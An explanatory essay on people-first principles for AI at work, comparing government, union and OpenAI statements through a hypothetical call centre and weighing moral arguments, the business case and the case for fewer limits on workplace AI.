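# People-first AI adoption: what ethical principles for AI at work require, and whether they change anything

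## What people-first principles say and what they apply to

People-first principles are published statements that artificial intelligence (AI) at work should serve and protect the people who work with it or under it. Governments, employers, unions and AI companies have issued such statements, some under the name "human-centred" or "worker-centred" AI, which means much the same thing. Their demands on employers overlap heavily and include giving workers a say before a system arrives, telling them what it does, keeping a person in charge of important decisions, treating groups fairly, protecting jobs and skills, and sharing the gains. Most of the statements are voluntary, though some of their demands also appear in law.

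AI is now a common part of working life in Europe. Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026) reports that 44% of employed euro area respondents to a European Central Bank survey used AI at least weekly and about 18% used it daily. Employers also use AI to monitor workers. In a survey of more than 70,000 workers across the EU, reported by the European Commission (2025), 30% used AI tools such as chatbots, and 37% said that employers were using AI and other tools to monitor working hours, though that figure includes monitoring without AI.

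### A call centre and its three uses of AI

To see what the principles apply to, suppose a company employs 300 agents to answer an energy supplier's customers. One program ranks job applicants, and recruiters interview only those near the top. A second drafts a reply to each customer's message, which the agent can send, edit or ignore. A third transcribes every call and scores it for tone, accuracy and length. Supervisors use the scores to set bonuses and to start disciplinary action against agents whose average drops too low.

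Agents still do the job with the drafting program's help, which is called augmentation. The ranking and scoring programs do part of the work of a recruiter or a supervisor. This is usually called algorithmic management, a term that covers any software, with or without AI, that assigns, monitors, rates or disciplines workers. If the company lets the drafting program send its replies unread and cuts the agents from 300 to 200, the program begins to replace agents. This is called automation, meaning that AI does the task instead of a person.

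An employer can use the same drafting software to assist agents or to replace them, so a principle has to cover how employers use a product as well as the product itself. A call centre could likewise use the same scoring program to treat its agents well or badly. Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that studies AI's effects on society, compared two uses of AI feedback in *Major Themes and Findings*. Workers who received the feedback as coaching could put it in context and follow the suggestions that made sense. When managers used such feedback to evaluate performance, the context was often lost and the results became somewhat arbitrary.

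A principle's protection also depends on which use of AI it was written for. A rule that a person must review every disciplinary decision protects an agent with a low score, but not one whose job the company cuts, because a person already made that decision.

### How common these uses are

The best recent figures on employers come from the Flash Eurobarometer of October 2026, a European Commission poll of small and medium-sized companies and somewhat larger "mid-caps". Of the companies surveyed, 42% were using AI or algorithmic management and another 21% planned to, according to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026). The call centre's mix of tools is not unusual. Customer service was the most common application, at 47%, with monitoring of performance and productivity at 36% and logistics, planning and staff scheduling at 30%.

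It is not entirely clear which companies the percentages for each application are based on. EUbusiness gives the 36% as a share of the companies interviewed, while the Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) presents the same figures as shares of the companies that already use the tools. The second reading fits better with the total of 42%, and it would mean that only about 15% of all the companies surveyed (36% of 42%) monitor performance this way. Most companies using the tools called their use limited and experimental. The poll also leaves out the largest employers and defines the tools broadly enough to include those that only make recommendations to a manager.

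Almost half of the companies (49%) said they do not trust AI or automated systems for decisions about staff. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) sets this figure beside the 42% that use the tools. The two figures are compatible, because a company can run a customer chatbot and still refuse to use AI for decisions about staff.

### Four statements of principle

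The most detailed of the four statements considered here is the U.S. Department of Labor's *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Well-being*, which officials prepared under an executive order of President Biden. It has eight principles:

- Worker empowerment, the "North Star" of the set: workers and their representatives know about AI systems and have genuine input into their design, testing, use and oversight.
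- Ethical development: developers design and train systems in a way that protects workers.
- Governance and human oversight: organisations have clear procedures for evaluating AI and keeping people in charge of it.
- Transparency: employers are open with workers and job seekers about the systems they use.
- Labour rights: AI does not undermine the right to organise, health and safety, pay and hours, or protection against discrimination and retaliation.
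- Enabling workers: AI assists people and improves job quality, a term that takes in pay, hours, security, autonomy, interest, learning and say in one's work.
- Support in transitions: employers help or retrain workers whose jobs change because of AI.
- Worker data: employers limit what they collect, use it only for legitimate business aims and look after it.

Few employers would object to principles this general. The best practices that accompany them are more specific. Employers "should not rely solely on AI" for significant employment decisions, which include hiring, scheduling, pay, discipline and dismissal. Any electronic monitoring should use the least invasive means that will serve a defined business purpose. Employers should avoid using a system that harms health and safety if they cannot sufficiently reduce the harm. The wording on money is weaker. Employers whose profits rise because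 of AI "can consider how workers can share in those benefits". Some of the other practices only restate the law, such as the one against using AI to cut wages that workers are legally due.

The Department made the whole document non-binding and added that an employer can commit to the principles "without implementing any of these best practices", so a company could sign up in good faith and change nothing. The U.S. Department of Labor's news release of 16 October 2024 announcing the best practices, *Department of Labor releases AI Best Practices roadmap for developers, employers*, now has a banner with the warning that, as of 20 January 2025, some releases may not reflect current policy. The banner is general and doesn't establish whether the Department has formally withdrawn the principles, but it would be unwise to cite them as the current administration's policy.

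*Bring your people along*, the Australian government's much shorter guidance for business owners and managers, describes a "people-first approach" in which AI is fully transparent, assists the team, informs work and supports people to do their best. It says AI should not replace people's judgement or their connection to work, undermine their skills, empathy and context, or make them feel redundant. It also calls meaningful consultation with workers "essential". Consultation means asking workers or their representatives for their views before a decision, without giving them a veto. Read literally, the line about judgement would stop the call centre from issuing a warning based on a score. The line about redundancy is odder because it concerns how people feel. An employer who was tactful about AI could follow it and still dismiss a third of the staff.

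Unions start from who holds power at work. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 47 British unions with 5.3 million members, set out its position in *Artificial intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, its evidence to a parliamentary committee. It wants the government to extend statutory collective bargaining to the introduction of new technology and AI, and to require workplace impact assessments and human oversight of high-risk decisions. It also wants workers to get a fair share of what it calls the digital dividend, and elected worker directors to hold a third of board seats in firms with more than 250 employees. The board requirement would apply to the call centre, which has 300 agents.

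The AI company's statement is a 13-page paper that OpenAI released on 6 April 2026. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) introduces it under the subtitle "Ideas to keep people first" and describes it as "a slate of people-first policy ideas". The company called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Two of the twenty ideas in OpenAI's summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, bear directly on employers. Workers would get formal input into how their employer uses AI, and productivity gains would be turned into better benefits, higher pay or shorter hours. To shorten hours, the paper proposes incentives for employers and unions to try a four-day, 32-hour week with no loss of pay, according to Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits*. The paper doesn't commit OpenAI, or any employer that buys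 its products, to any of this. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that a main concern among the paper's readers was whether to trust the company's words and motives.

All four statements favour giving workers some say and prefer AI that improves jobs, but they disagree on what that say should be. The Australian guidance asks only for consultation. The U.S. Department of Labor asks for genuine input, and for good-faith bargaining where a union already represents the workers. The TUC wants a legal right to bargain. OpenAI proposes "a formal way to collaborate with management". *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, a critical essay on OpenAI's paper, notes that this sounds like a union, though the paper never mentions collective bargaining. The difference matters because an employer can claim to have consulted workers who heard about a system only shortly before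 it was installed. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that such workers have no real influence over the system.

The four documents differ less on jobs than their tone suggests, and none of them would forbid the call centre from cutting its agents from 300 to 200. The American document says employers should prioritise retraining displaced workers and moving them to other jobs "whenever feasible". The TUC asks for state support and more employer spending on training, and OpenAI proposes stronger safety nets.

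### What the call centre would have to do

The table below lists the conduct that each of the six common principles calls for. It mostly follows the American best practices because they are specific enough to apply. The last row draws on the TUC and OpenAI.

| Principle | What the call centre would do | What it would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Worker say | Ask agents or their union about the scoring program before buying it, then run a pilot with them | Choosing and installing the program first and asking afterwards |
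| Transparency | Tell applicants that a program ranks them; tell agents what it records and why; let them see and correct the data behind a decision | Scoring calls in secret |
| Human oversight | Have a trained supervisor examine the case before any warning or bonus cut, and offer an appeal | Rejecting, fining or disciplining anyone on a score alone |
| Fairness | Check the ranking and scoring programs for unequal effects by race, sex, age and disability, before and during use | Keeping a program whose unequal effects it cannot reduce |
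| Jobs and skills | Train agents to use the drafting program; offer displaced agents other posts where it can | Dismissing agents whom it could feasibly move or retrain |
| Shared gains | Put part of the savings into pay, benefits or shorter hours | Keeping the whole of the savings |

How much work a row requires depends on how strictly the company reads it. For human oversight, if 15 agents fall below the threshold in a month and a supervisor listens to 20 six-minute calls for each of them, the review would take 30 hours. Approving the same 15 warnings from a list of scores would take a few minutes, and the company could call either procedure human review.

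### From principle to slogan

Three questions distinguish a principle from a slogan: whether it forbids something the employer would otherwise do, whether employers comply with it, and whether workers or organisations are better off as a result.

The Eurobarometer shows why the first question is what a principle forbids. EUbusiness reports that 90% of companies in the survey said people take the decisions, and that only 2% of decisions were fully automated. A principle against relying solely on AI would therefore change little at most of these companies, by their own account. It would change more only if "people take the decisions" had to mean the 30 hours of listening rather than the few minutes of approval, and a poll of employers can't show which of the two is happening.

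A company may write a demanding rule and not follow it, so checking compliance requires looking at what supervisors do with the scores. Even full compliance may not improve outcomes for workers. A supervisor may listen to all 300 calls and uphold every warning, which would keep the company's promise without benefiting any agent. Employers' opinions are again a poor substitute for measurement. In the Eurobarometer, 75% of companies believed that AI and algorithmic management would improve job quality, but this is a forecast by the people buying the systems.

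People who accept all three questions still disagree about the principles, and four views are common. The first is that employers owe these limits to their workers, whether or not the limits are profitable. The second, the business case, is that the limits are profitable because workers make better use of a system they understand, trust and helped to choose. The third is that there should be fewer limits, because extra consultation and review slow down adoption, which harms customers and the workers themselves. The fourth is that the principles are ethics washing, slogans that employers and AI companies publish to gain reputation or avoid regulation without changing their conduct.

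## The case that employers owe these limits to workers

Employers' obligations to workers hold in bad years as well as good ones, so the moral case for people-first principles cannot depend on whether the principles make the company money. Anyone making that case has to explain why the call centre's agents have any claim over how the company uses its own software. Philosophers have based such a claim on the grounds that people need to know the rules they work under, that unaccountable power is wrong, and that it is wrong to use a person merely as a tool.

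### Knowing the rules

In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to identify weak teachers and used its results in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could find nobody to explain the firings to them. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher whose colleagues had lost their jobs, asked how anyone could justify evaluating people by a measure they could not explain. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses this case in *The Right to Explanation* (2021) to argue that people in the teachers' position have a right to an explanation.

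Vredenburgh uses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of rights, in which a right limits a decision-maker's discretion because unlimited discretion would have unacceptable results. The limit must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, and protect it better than the alternatives would. It must also impose a burden that nobody affected could reasonably reject.

The interest at stake is informed self-advocacy, Vredenburgh's term for being able to influence the rules, plan one's conduct to meet them, and challenge mistakes or unfairness afterwards. An agent might object that the scoring program gives long calls low scores, learn how to raise a score, or contest one based on a garbled transcript. This interest becomes weighty in hierarchies that people cannot easily avoid, which for Vredenburgh include private firms that control goods people can hardly do without,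 such as the chance to save money and contribute to society.

Evidence of unfairness is a poor substitute for an explanation. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and complained to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Vredenburgh argues that most applicants with the same evidence but no lawyer in the family would not have known what to do with it.

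The company owes workers the general rule, the main reasons for it, and some account of what people usually have to do to meet it. For the scoring program, the company would tell agents that calls are scored on tone, accuracy and length, why short calls score higher, and what tends to raise a score. Agents would also need free help from someone who understands the system, such as a union representative, and a way to appeal, since an explanation alone cannot overturn a decision. The argument does not require the company to publish the code, write a personal explanation for each agent, or have a person make the initial decision.

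Job applicants have a weaker claim. Vredenburgh treats one employer's decision about one application as lower-stakes than a refusal of credit, for example, and leaves open how many labour-market decisions require an explanation. American discrimination law, which Vredenburgh uses as a model, makes employers justify a hiring practice once the figures show a suspicious pattern. A promise to explain every rejection would go further than this argument requires.

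Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, objects that the explanations people want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and proposes judging the systems by their outcomes instead. Vredenburgh replies, in part, that a general rule is often a sufficient explanation. To detect welfare overpayments, the Australian government used a program that spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year. Once campaigners publicised the method, people with seasonal work could see why their debt notices were wrong. That formula was simple, but there may be no simple and accurate description of how a neural network scores tone of voice.

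Vredenburgh has a stricter answer for such systems. Where the stakes are high and the decision imposes a harm, the right prohibits any procedure whose rules people have no opportunity to understand. A call centre could not dismiss agents for a low tone score if it could not tell them what lowers the score, however well the score predicted customers' complaints. If Taylor's objection is correct, this prohibition would apply to more programs.

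### Seeing the point of the work

In *Freedom at Work* (2022), Vredenburgh gives another reason to explain decisions, which would hold even if every decision were fair. Vredenburgh imagines a society made perfectly just by an algorithm too complicated for anyone to understand, and expects many people to feel that something is still wrong. Drawing on Hegel, Vredenburgh argues that part of being free is understanding whether the institutions one lives in deserve support, and acting accordingly. People whom those institutions systematically keep from understanding this are alienated, even if the institutions are good.

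This matters at work because no job description covers everything, and workers need to know what the job is for to fill the gaps. Vredenburgh gives the example of Ayesha, a gig worker in Hyderabad who judges whether two photographs show the same Uber driver with and without a beard. People who label images may not know that they are building a database, much less what it is for.

In Vredenburgh's account, workers lose sight of the purpose of their work less because code is complicated than because they have no colleagues or managers to ask, or because a measure replaces the goal it stood for, as when teachers teach to the test. Agents who thought their job was to solve customers' problems could find that, under the scoring program, their job had become keeping calls short.

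Under this argument, the company owes agents an honest explanation of what the score is for, and probably a manager who can answer questions about it, but the purpose need not be a good one. If the company truthfully said that it scored calls to fit more of them into each shift, it would have given the required explanation, and agents who disliked the answer would have better grounds for organising against it. Vredenburgh accepts that no amount of transparency makes it rational to identify with an objectionable or pointless job.

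### Power that answers to nobody

The political philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is concerned with what bosses can do to workers, whether or not they explain it. Macedo's *Introduction* to her book *Private Government* says that private government exists wherever authorities with arbitrary, unaccountable power can order people about and punish disobedience. Anderson thinks most American workplaces fit this description. In the preface, she cites Walmart's ban on casual remarks during working time, which the company called "time theft", and Apple's bag searches, which made shop staff wait up to half an hour a day without pay. Under employment at will, the American default, employers can also dismiss people for much of what they say and do outside work.

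The argument relies on the republican idea of freedom, named after republics rather than the American party. On this view, a person is free only if nobody holds arbitrary power over them. If a kindly supervisor ignores low scores, nobody is interfering with the agents, but the supervisor could start punishing them tomorrow without giving a reason. A republican would say they are already unfree. In *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, Muldoon and Raekstad (2022) apply the idea to ride-hailing and food delivery, and argue that certain algorithms can facilitate new relationships of domination. The software has no will of its own, so the agents' complaint would be against the people who control its settings.

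To make its power less arbitrary, the call centre would have to announce its threshold in advance, hear an agent's side before issuing a warning, and allow an appeal to someone other than the supervisor who issued it. Anderson also wants workers to have "some share of autonomy in workplace decisions", while accepting that firms need hierarchy and that full workplace democracy may not be feasible. Consultation alone does not give workers that share, and the TUC's proposals for bargaining rights and worker directors come much closer.

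The strength of the case for such rights depends on what else restrains the employer. Breen and Hirvonen (2022), in *Workplace Democracy and Republican Freedom*, point out that the republican argument treats democracy at work as a means of securing freedom. If courts and legislation restrained the call centre equally well, the argument for worker directors would be weaker.

Anderson's argument can even support using software. If the company publishes a scoring rule and supervisors cannot depart from it, agents are less exposed to a supervisor's moods, though whoever controls the rule can still rewrite it overnight.

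### Using people merely as means

Immanuel Kant held that one must never treat a person "merely as a means". The word "merely" matters because people use one another all the time. *Treating Persons as Means*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of customers who use waiters to get a meal and waiters who use customers to get tips. Kant's example of wrongful use is a borrower who promises to repay a loan without intending to. On the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's reading, the lie is wrong because it prevents the lender from choosing whether to contribute to the borrower's real aim.

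The call centre would do something similar if it told agents that it stored their corrections to drafted replies for quality control, then used them to train the program that would replace the agents. But secrecy alone may not be enough to make this wrong. The encyclopedia describes lost hikers who secretly follow a stranger down a mountain, which hardly seems a serious wrong. One explanation is that concealment wrongs people only if it takes away a choice they had a right to. Anyone who objects to secret monitoring would then first have to show that workers have a right to know about it, and Vredenburgh's argument is one way to show that.

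Hughes (2018), in *Paying People to Risk Life or Limb*, draws a more demanding conclusion from Kant. In Hughes's example, a couple in a mountain cabin pay a courier 50% extra to bring truffles for their dinner up a dangerous road in a storm. The courier has plenty of work on safer routes, so the extra money is the only reason to accept, and taking the risk is the means of earning it. Hughes argues that it is normally wrong to offer work on those terms unless something very important, such as the worker's survival, depends on the pay. Employers therefore usually cannot excuse a missing safety measure by paying more, even if their workers would prefer the money. If the scoring program drove agents at a pace that seriously damaged their health, a bonus would not excuse it. Hughes's argument concerns death, illness and serious injury, so it does not cover a score that is merely unpleasant.

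### Why none of these arguments forbids automation

Suppose the call centre tells its agents a year ahead that the drafting program will take over simple enquiries, explains how it will choose the 100 people who must leave, bargains over the terms with their union and hears appeals. It has then given the explanation Vredenburgh asks for and deceived nobody, and its power to dismiss is no longer arbitrary in Anderson's sense, or is much less so. Kant also requires people to treat one another as ends. This separate duty could support help with retraining or finding work, but a duty to help workers does not require the employer to keep them in a particular job.

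An argument for forbidding the cuts would need a further premise about what workers lose with their jobs. One candidate comes from *Radical Republicanism and the Future of Work*, which holds that people lack economic freedom when someone has arbitrary power to undermine their access to the economic capabilities they need to be equal citizens. An employer who can end a livelihood at will has that kind of power, so the premise applies to automation.

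Even so, the paper's remedies include an unconditional basic income as well as public ownership and workplace democracy. If dismissed agents kept an adequate income and their standing as citizens, much of the objection to automating their jobs would disappear. A general ban would need the stronger premise that workers have a claim to the job itself, whatever they receive in its place. That premise would also have protected the jobs of manual telephone exchange operators, which few people would accept.

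### Consent, human bosses and the rights of owners

Agents took the job and can leave it, and many people think this settles what the company owes them. In Anderson's book, the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that leaving is as hard as Anderson claims, and argues that firms often cater to what workers want from a job. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, another critic in the book, notes that changing employers is generally easier than changing countries, that people have more choice over their job than their citizenship, and that democratic governments can regulate employers.

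Anderson replies that bosses have authority over workers even though workers can quit, just as Mussolini was a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. She also compares employment with coverture, the old marriage law that gave a husband control of his wife's property and wages. Women's consent to marry did not make these terms fair, and an easy right to divorce would not have made them fair either, because any new marriage would have had the same terms.

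The comparison depends on whether other employers offer much the same terms. An agent with five job offers is in a different position from one in a town with a single large employer. Capasso (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* that neither leaving nor speaking up is a sufficient answer to the power structures of AI-managed work. Also, an agent who joined before the company bought the scoring program never agreed to it. The company can say only that staying counts as agreement, which is unconvincing if leaving means months without pay.

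The objection is partly right. If a company discloses its terms in advance to people with decent alternatives, their agreement matters, particularly as a reason against demands for a greater say or a share of the gains. It does not excuse secrecy, because nobody can agree to a rule they have not heard of. If Hughes is right, it does not excuse serious danger either.

Another objection is that human managers are opaque and arbitrary too. Vredenburgh agrees, and opens the first paper with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which officials arrest and execute a man without telling him the charge. The right to explanation covers a supervisor's hunch as much as a program's score. The objection therefore doesn't excuse opaque software, but it does count against any principle that treats a human decision as a protection in itself. If the program's rules are clear and the supervisor's reasons are not, Vredenburgh's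 argument is a reason to prefer the program.

Owners may also say that how they produce is their own business. Anderson accepts much of this, since no contract can foresee every task and managers need discretion to coordinate work. But she replies that the need for coordination does not justify letting a boss control what workers say at home or punish them without a hearing, and that the law gives employers these powers. The objection therefore fails as a defence of arbitrary discipline, but it still holds for the choice of technology, including the choice to automate, because the arguments from explanation, power and use leave that choice open.

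### Limits, and considerations to be weighed

An employer that says it puts people first may mean that it accepts limits, which rule out certain conduct even when that conduct would be profitable. It may instead mean that it treats workers' interests as a consideration, which a large enough saving can outweigh.

Kant's ban is the strictest kind of limit. A surgeon may not cut up one unwilling person to save five others, so a company certainly may not deceive its agents to save money. Vredenburgh's right is less absolute, because cost helps determine what the right includes. But once its content is settled, an employer may not set the right aside whenever doing so would be profitable. Anderson accepts that the costs and benefits of different ways of governing a workplace need assessing, but not that workers' dignity should depend on their market value.

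At the call centre, a proper review of low scores would take 30 hours a month. That is less than a fifth of one full-time supervisor's month, which is hard to call intolerable for a company with 300 agents. As long as review takes so little time, an outsider would see no difference between a company that treats it as a limit and one that treats it as a consideration. If the company could not spare the hours, a limit would require it to stop issuing warnings based on scores, while a consideration would let it weigh the time against the benefit and go back to approving warnings from a list.

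Published principles often mix limits with commitments that can be weighed against cost, without distinguishing them. The American best practices word the rule against relying solely on AI as a limit, but they call for retraining displaced workers "whenever feasible," which leaves room to weigh the cost. The moral arguments give agents facing automation little ground for demanding more.

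## The business case for putting people first, and the case for fewer limits

An employer that rejects the moral arguments may still put people first because it expects to profit. Critics of this business case also argue from results, but they expect limits on AI at work to do companies, customers and workers more harm than good.

### How trust is supposed to pay

The call centre's drafting program shows how the business case is meant to work. Agents who helped to choose the program, and who know what it means for their jobs, are more likely to trust it. Agents who trust it use it instead of typing every reply themselves. They use it daily, so they notice when it quotes last year's tariff, and they report the fault because they don't expect to suffer for doing so. The company fixes the program, takes up the new uses that agents suggest, and gains more than it spent on consulting them. If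 any of these steps fails, the company gets little back for what it spent.

Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford University and two colleagues studied the middle of this chain at a law firm. They spent nearly two years observing two divisions that were almost identical in practice area, size and pay, according to an October 2026 report by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. Both divisions had the same tool for drafting contracts. One manager presented it to paralegals as a way to work faster. The other asked paralegals which tasks bored them and what they had always wanted time to do. Paralegals in the second division used the tool 58% more than those in the first and experimented with it 70% more. They also began to use it for legal research.

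Besides a better pitch, the second manager's paralegals got training, weekly lunches to share what they had learned, sessions with the vendor and time each week to explore. With only two divisions and no random assignment, the comparison can't separate the effect of the message from that of the free time or a better manager. Karunakaran thinks the message and the resources belong together, because without resources employees treat the promise as "little more than cheap talk". More use also may not raise profits, since paralegals could experiment for hours without earning the firm anything.

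### What the other studies can show

None of the other studies below randomly assigned employers or workers to a people-first approach either, so they can show that the approach is correlated with good results but not that it causes them.

The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a British research body, studied eight organisations, including a bank, a law firm and a hospital trust. IFOW's *'A People Challenge, Not a Tech One'* (2026) reports low uptake and poor returns where employers excluded employees from decisions, and stronger, more lasting adoption where they favoured openness and dialogue. Seven of the organisations took part in action research, in which researchers help an organisation to change while they study it. The six-stage process ended with a review of the outcomes. According to CIPD, the British professional body for human resources and IFOW's partner in the project,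 only two of the seven completed all six stages. The other five got no further than the fourth, so they never reached the review.

IFOW did no more than observe the eighth organisation, a large company it calls LargeCo. This case comes closest to showing the chain breaking. LargeCo introduced an AI writing assistant in early 2024. Employees had no part in decisions about AI, and few knew the company's strategy. Leaders suggested the assistant could produce essential documents in half a day, but only a small group of users saved time. By the end of the research, the company was close to dropping it. CIPD treats the case as a lesson in employee participation, but it also reports that LargeCo was rolling out a better tool at the time, so employees may have ignored the first one because it was worse.

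At InnovationCo, CIPD's name for a small innovation company inside a larger public body, the research led managers to pause internal innovation processes and look at how AI would change engineers' work. CIPD lists the results as a proposed panel on work design, a possible early approach to the unions and new measures of success under consideration. These are still plans, and nobody yet knows whether the pause was worthwhile. At the bank, a senior leader told IFOW that a technology company was selling a 20% productivity gain and that there was no way to measure it. If the bank can't measure what a tool is worth, it will also struggle to measure the extra value of involving its staff.

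The people who ran this project had reasons to hope for a favourable result. The six-stage process is part of the doctoral work of Anna Thomas, who led the research team. CIPD represents the human resources profession, which would gain influence if AI adoption were mainly about people. Its announcement of the project said that human resources could "play a central role". The UK government paid for the programme.

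Partnership on AI's *When Companies Listen to Employees About AI, Everyone Benefits* is based on interviews with two leaders at IBM and two at EXL, a data and AI company with more than 65,000 employees. EXL also developed a survey of 5,500 of its employees about its rules for using AI. Partnership on AI concludes that clear rules improve both compliance and innovation, but neither case includes a comparison with a company that ignored its staff. Both companies had joined a programme that Partnership on AI helped to launch, and EXL also sells advice on responsible AI. CECP (2025), a business group that co-led the programme, quoted an EXL lawyer who said the programme had given the company "validation" for work it had already done. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) likewise announced that companies with more advanced responsible-AI measures were doing better than others, based on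 companies' own reports of their gains.

The largest study has no such commercial interest behind it. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Attention and Firm Innovation* (Xiong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) searched 2,452 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives report to investors, for references to the responsible use of AI. The calls were held between 2011 and 2021 by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The researchers then looked at patents in the following year, using 2,670 observations, each covering one company in one year. After adjustment for size, industry, research spending and other factors, companies whose executives had mentioned responsible AI at least once filed nearly twice as many patents as the rest. The gap shrank to about 18% when the researchers reweighted the sample to make the two groups more alike.

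Xiong and colleagues say their results are consistent with a causal effect but do not prove one. Inventive companies may simply be more likely to talk about responsible AI. The University of Westminster's press release, *Westminster research finds that companies prioritising ethics in AI are more productive* (2026), goes beyond the study, which counted patents and did not measure productivity.

One remark to investors is also weak evidence of how a company treats its staff. The number of remarks made no significant difference to patents. Xiong and colleagues report that steady attention to responsible AI works better than occasional attention, but they measure steadiness by the standard deviation of mentions over several years, which is higher when attention is erratic.

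Results also differed by principle. Companies whose executives talked about making AI understandable, or about protecting people's power to decide, filed more patents. Those whose executives talked about fairness filed roughly a third fewer, though the statistical evidence for this is weak. Xiong and colleagues suggest that fairness work may draw engineers away from research and slow experiments, which is roughly what critics of the limits would expect.

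### Where an employer needs workers' goodwill

Even if every step in this argument is right, it gives employers a reason to put people first only where they need workers' cooperation. Investors in People (2025), a British organisation that accredits employers, cites a study in which call-centre workers approved of AI tools that helped them serve customers and reacted badly to tools that monitored them. A company has to persuade agents to use a tool that drafts replies, because they can ignore the drafts, but a monitoring program can score their calls whether they trust it or not.

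The agents' resentment might still harm the company if they resigned, or if they learned to meet the program's criteria while serving customers worse. But this harm is less direct, and a company with plenty of applicants might accept it. The business case is therefore strongest for augmentation, weaker for algorithmic management, and weakest for automation, where the company no longer needs the cooperation of the people it dismisses.

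### The case for fewer limits

A person can want fewer limits and still care about workers. Suppose the drafting program would save each of the 300 agents 20 minutes a day. If the company held a three-month consultation before installing it, agents would spend 6,500 hours over those roughly 65 working days on repetitive typing that the program could have spared them, and customers with wrong bills would wait longer.

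Delay can also leave workers with less fair evaluations. If supervisors have been giving their friends higher marks, a program that applies one standard to every call may be an improvement, and each month of consultation prolongs the favouritism. Human review of the program's decisions may bring some of that favouritism back, and it can also add errors. If 5 of a program's 100 warnings are wrong, a supervisor who corrects 4 of them but overturns 10 sound warnings raises the number of wrong decisions from 5 to 11. Whether this happens in practice depends on how accurate reviewers and programs are together.

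Competition makes each of these drawbacks more serious. If a rival installs the same software immediately, cuts its prices and wins the energy supplier's contract, the careful company's agents lose their jobs anyway.

These are good arguments against slow or badly designed procedures, but they depend on large assumptions about the software. The 6,500 hours exist only if the program works and agents use it. LargeCo's leaders expected large savings too, and a pilot with a few willing agents would have tested that expectation cheaply. A uniform standard helps agents only if it is accurate, because a program that misunderstands a regional accent will do so on every call. The argument from competition counts against limits that one company adopts alone. It is much weaker against a law that also binds the company's rivals, although call centres abroad might escape it.

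Executives tend to express this view as a plan for growth. A senior technology leader at LargeCo told IFOW's researchers that the company could double its business without doubling its team. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic artificial intelligence* (Ahern, 2026) describes two employers that acted on similar hopes. One was the consulting firm Accenture, whose chief executive, Julie Sweet, announced in 2025 that it would invest in retraining staff and that people it could not viably retrain would leave quickly. Ahern, a company-law scholar at Trinity College Dublin, criticises the announcement for its lack of empathy. Yet the policy is arguably compatible with the American best practices, which recommend retraining only "whenever feasible".

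Commonwealth Bank of Australia planned to replace 45 call-centre workers with a chatbot, including a long-serving employee who had spent years helping to train it. The bank had to reverse the plan and admitted mistakes over respect and support. Its experience supports the business case in one way, since employees who see a colleague lose a job after improving a system have good reason to keep quiet about the next system's faults. But this risk restrains companies only when people find out what they have done. Ahern also describes "AI-masking", in which companies understate their use of AI to avoid scrutiny, including of job cuts.

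### What directors may do for employees

Managers sometimes defend job cuts by saying the law obliges them to put shareholders first. Directors do have a duty to act in the best interests of the company, and Ahern compares four ways countries with British-derived company law have written this duty down.

| Legal model | Countries | What directors owe employees |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder primacy | Australia, Ireland, South Africa | They may consider employees' interests but need not |
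| Enlightened shareholder value | United Kingdom | They must "have regard to" employees' interests while promoting the company's long-term success for shareholders |
| Stakeholder-friendly | Canada, New Zealand | The statute expressly allows them to consider employees' interests |
| Stakeholder value | India | They must act in the best interests of employees as well as the company, shareholders and community, with no stated order of priority |

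All four leave the call centre's directors free to spend money on retraining, or to keep agents on longer than the next quarter's profits would justify, if they honestly believe this serves the company. Courts rarely second-guess such judgements. When the campaign group ClientEarth challenged how Shell's board had dealt with climate change, an English court treated weighing competing considerations as a commercial matter for directors. The law protects directors less when they make a sacrifice they expect to harm the company permanently. In Britain, for example, employees' interests do not override those of shareholders.

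The same freedom protects directors who do very little. Ahern thinks a British board's decision to replace workers with AI would probably be safe from challenge if the minutes recorded even a cursory discussion of employees' interests. Employees generally cannot enforce the duty themselves, because the usual route is a derivative action, a lawsuit on the company's behalf, which most countries reserve mainly for shareholders. South Africa lets trade unions bring one, but India does not let employees do so, even though its version of the duty names them. New Zealand's government has proposed removing its clause.

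Ahern argues that boards should go further than the law requires by talking to employees early and offering retraining where they can. Ahern's main reasons are morale, staff retention and reputation, so the advice depends largely on the business case. It offers less to workers whose employer would lose little by treating them badly.

### When putting people first does not pay

If people-first AI adoption always increased profits, a well-informed employer would choose it without needing an ethical principle, just as it would choose cheaper electricity. A principle makes a difference when following it reduces profits.

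Invented but plausible figures show where that point might come. Suppose each agent costs the call centre £30,000 a year, and reviewing low scores properly takes 30 hours a month at £25 an hour. The reviews would cost £9,000 a year, which a small improvement in trust could easily repay. Keeping the 100 agents whom the drafting program could replace would cost £3 million a year. If keeping them made the other 200 agents 5% more productive, the gain would be worth about £300,000, a tenth of the cost. On figures like these, the business case supports notice, pilots, explanations and review, but not keeping the jobs.

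A defender of the business case can reply that this sum treats each decision separately. Agents watch what happens to their colleagues, and they know that an employer who keeps promises only when they are profitable will break one that becomes unprofitable. Such an employer may never earn the trust that makes agents report faults. A company might therefore profit overall from binding itself in advance, even though keeping its word would sometimes lose it money. It could, for instance, agree with the union that no agent will lose a job because of a fault report or a suggestion.

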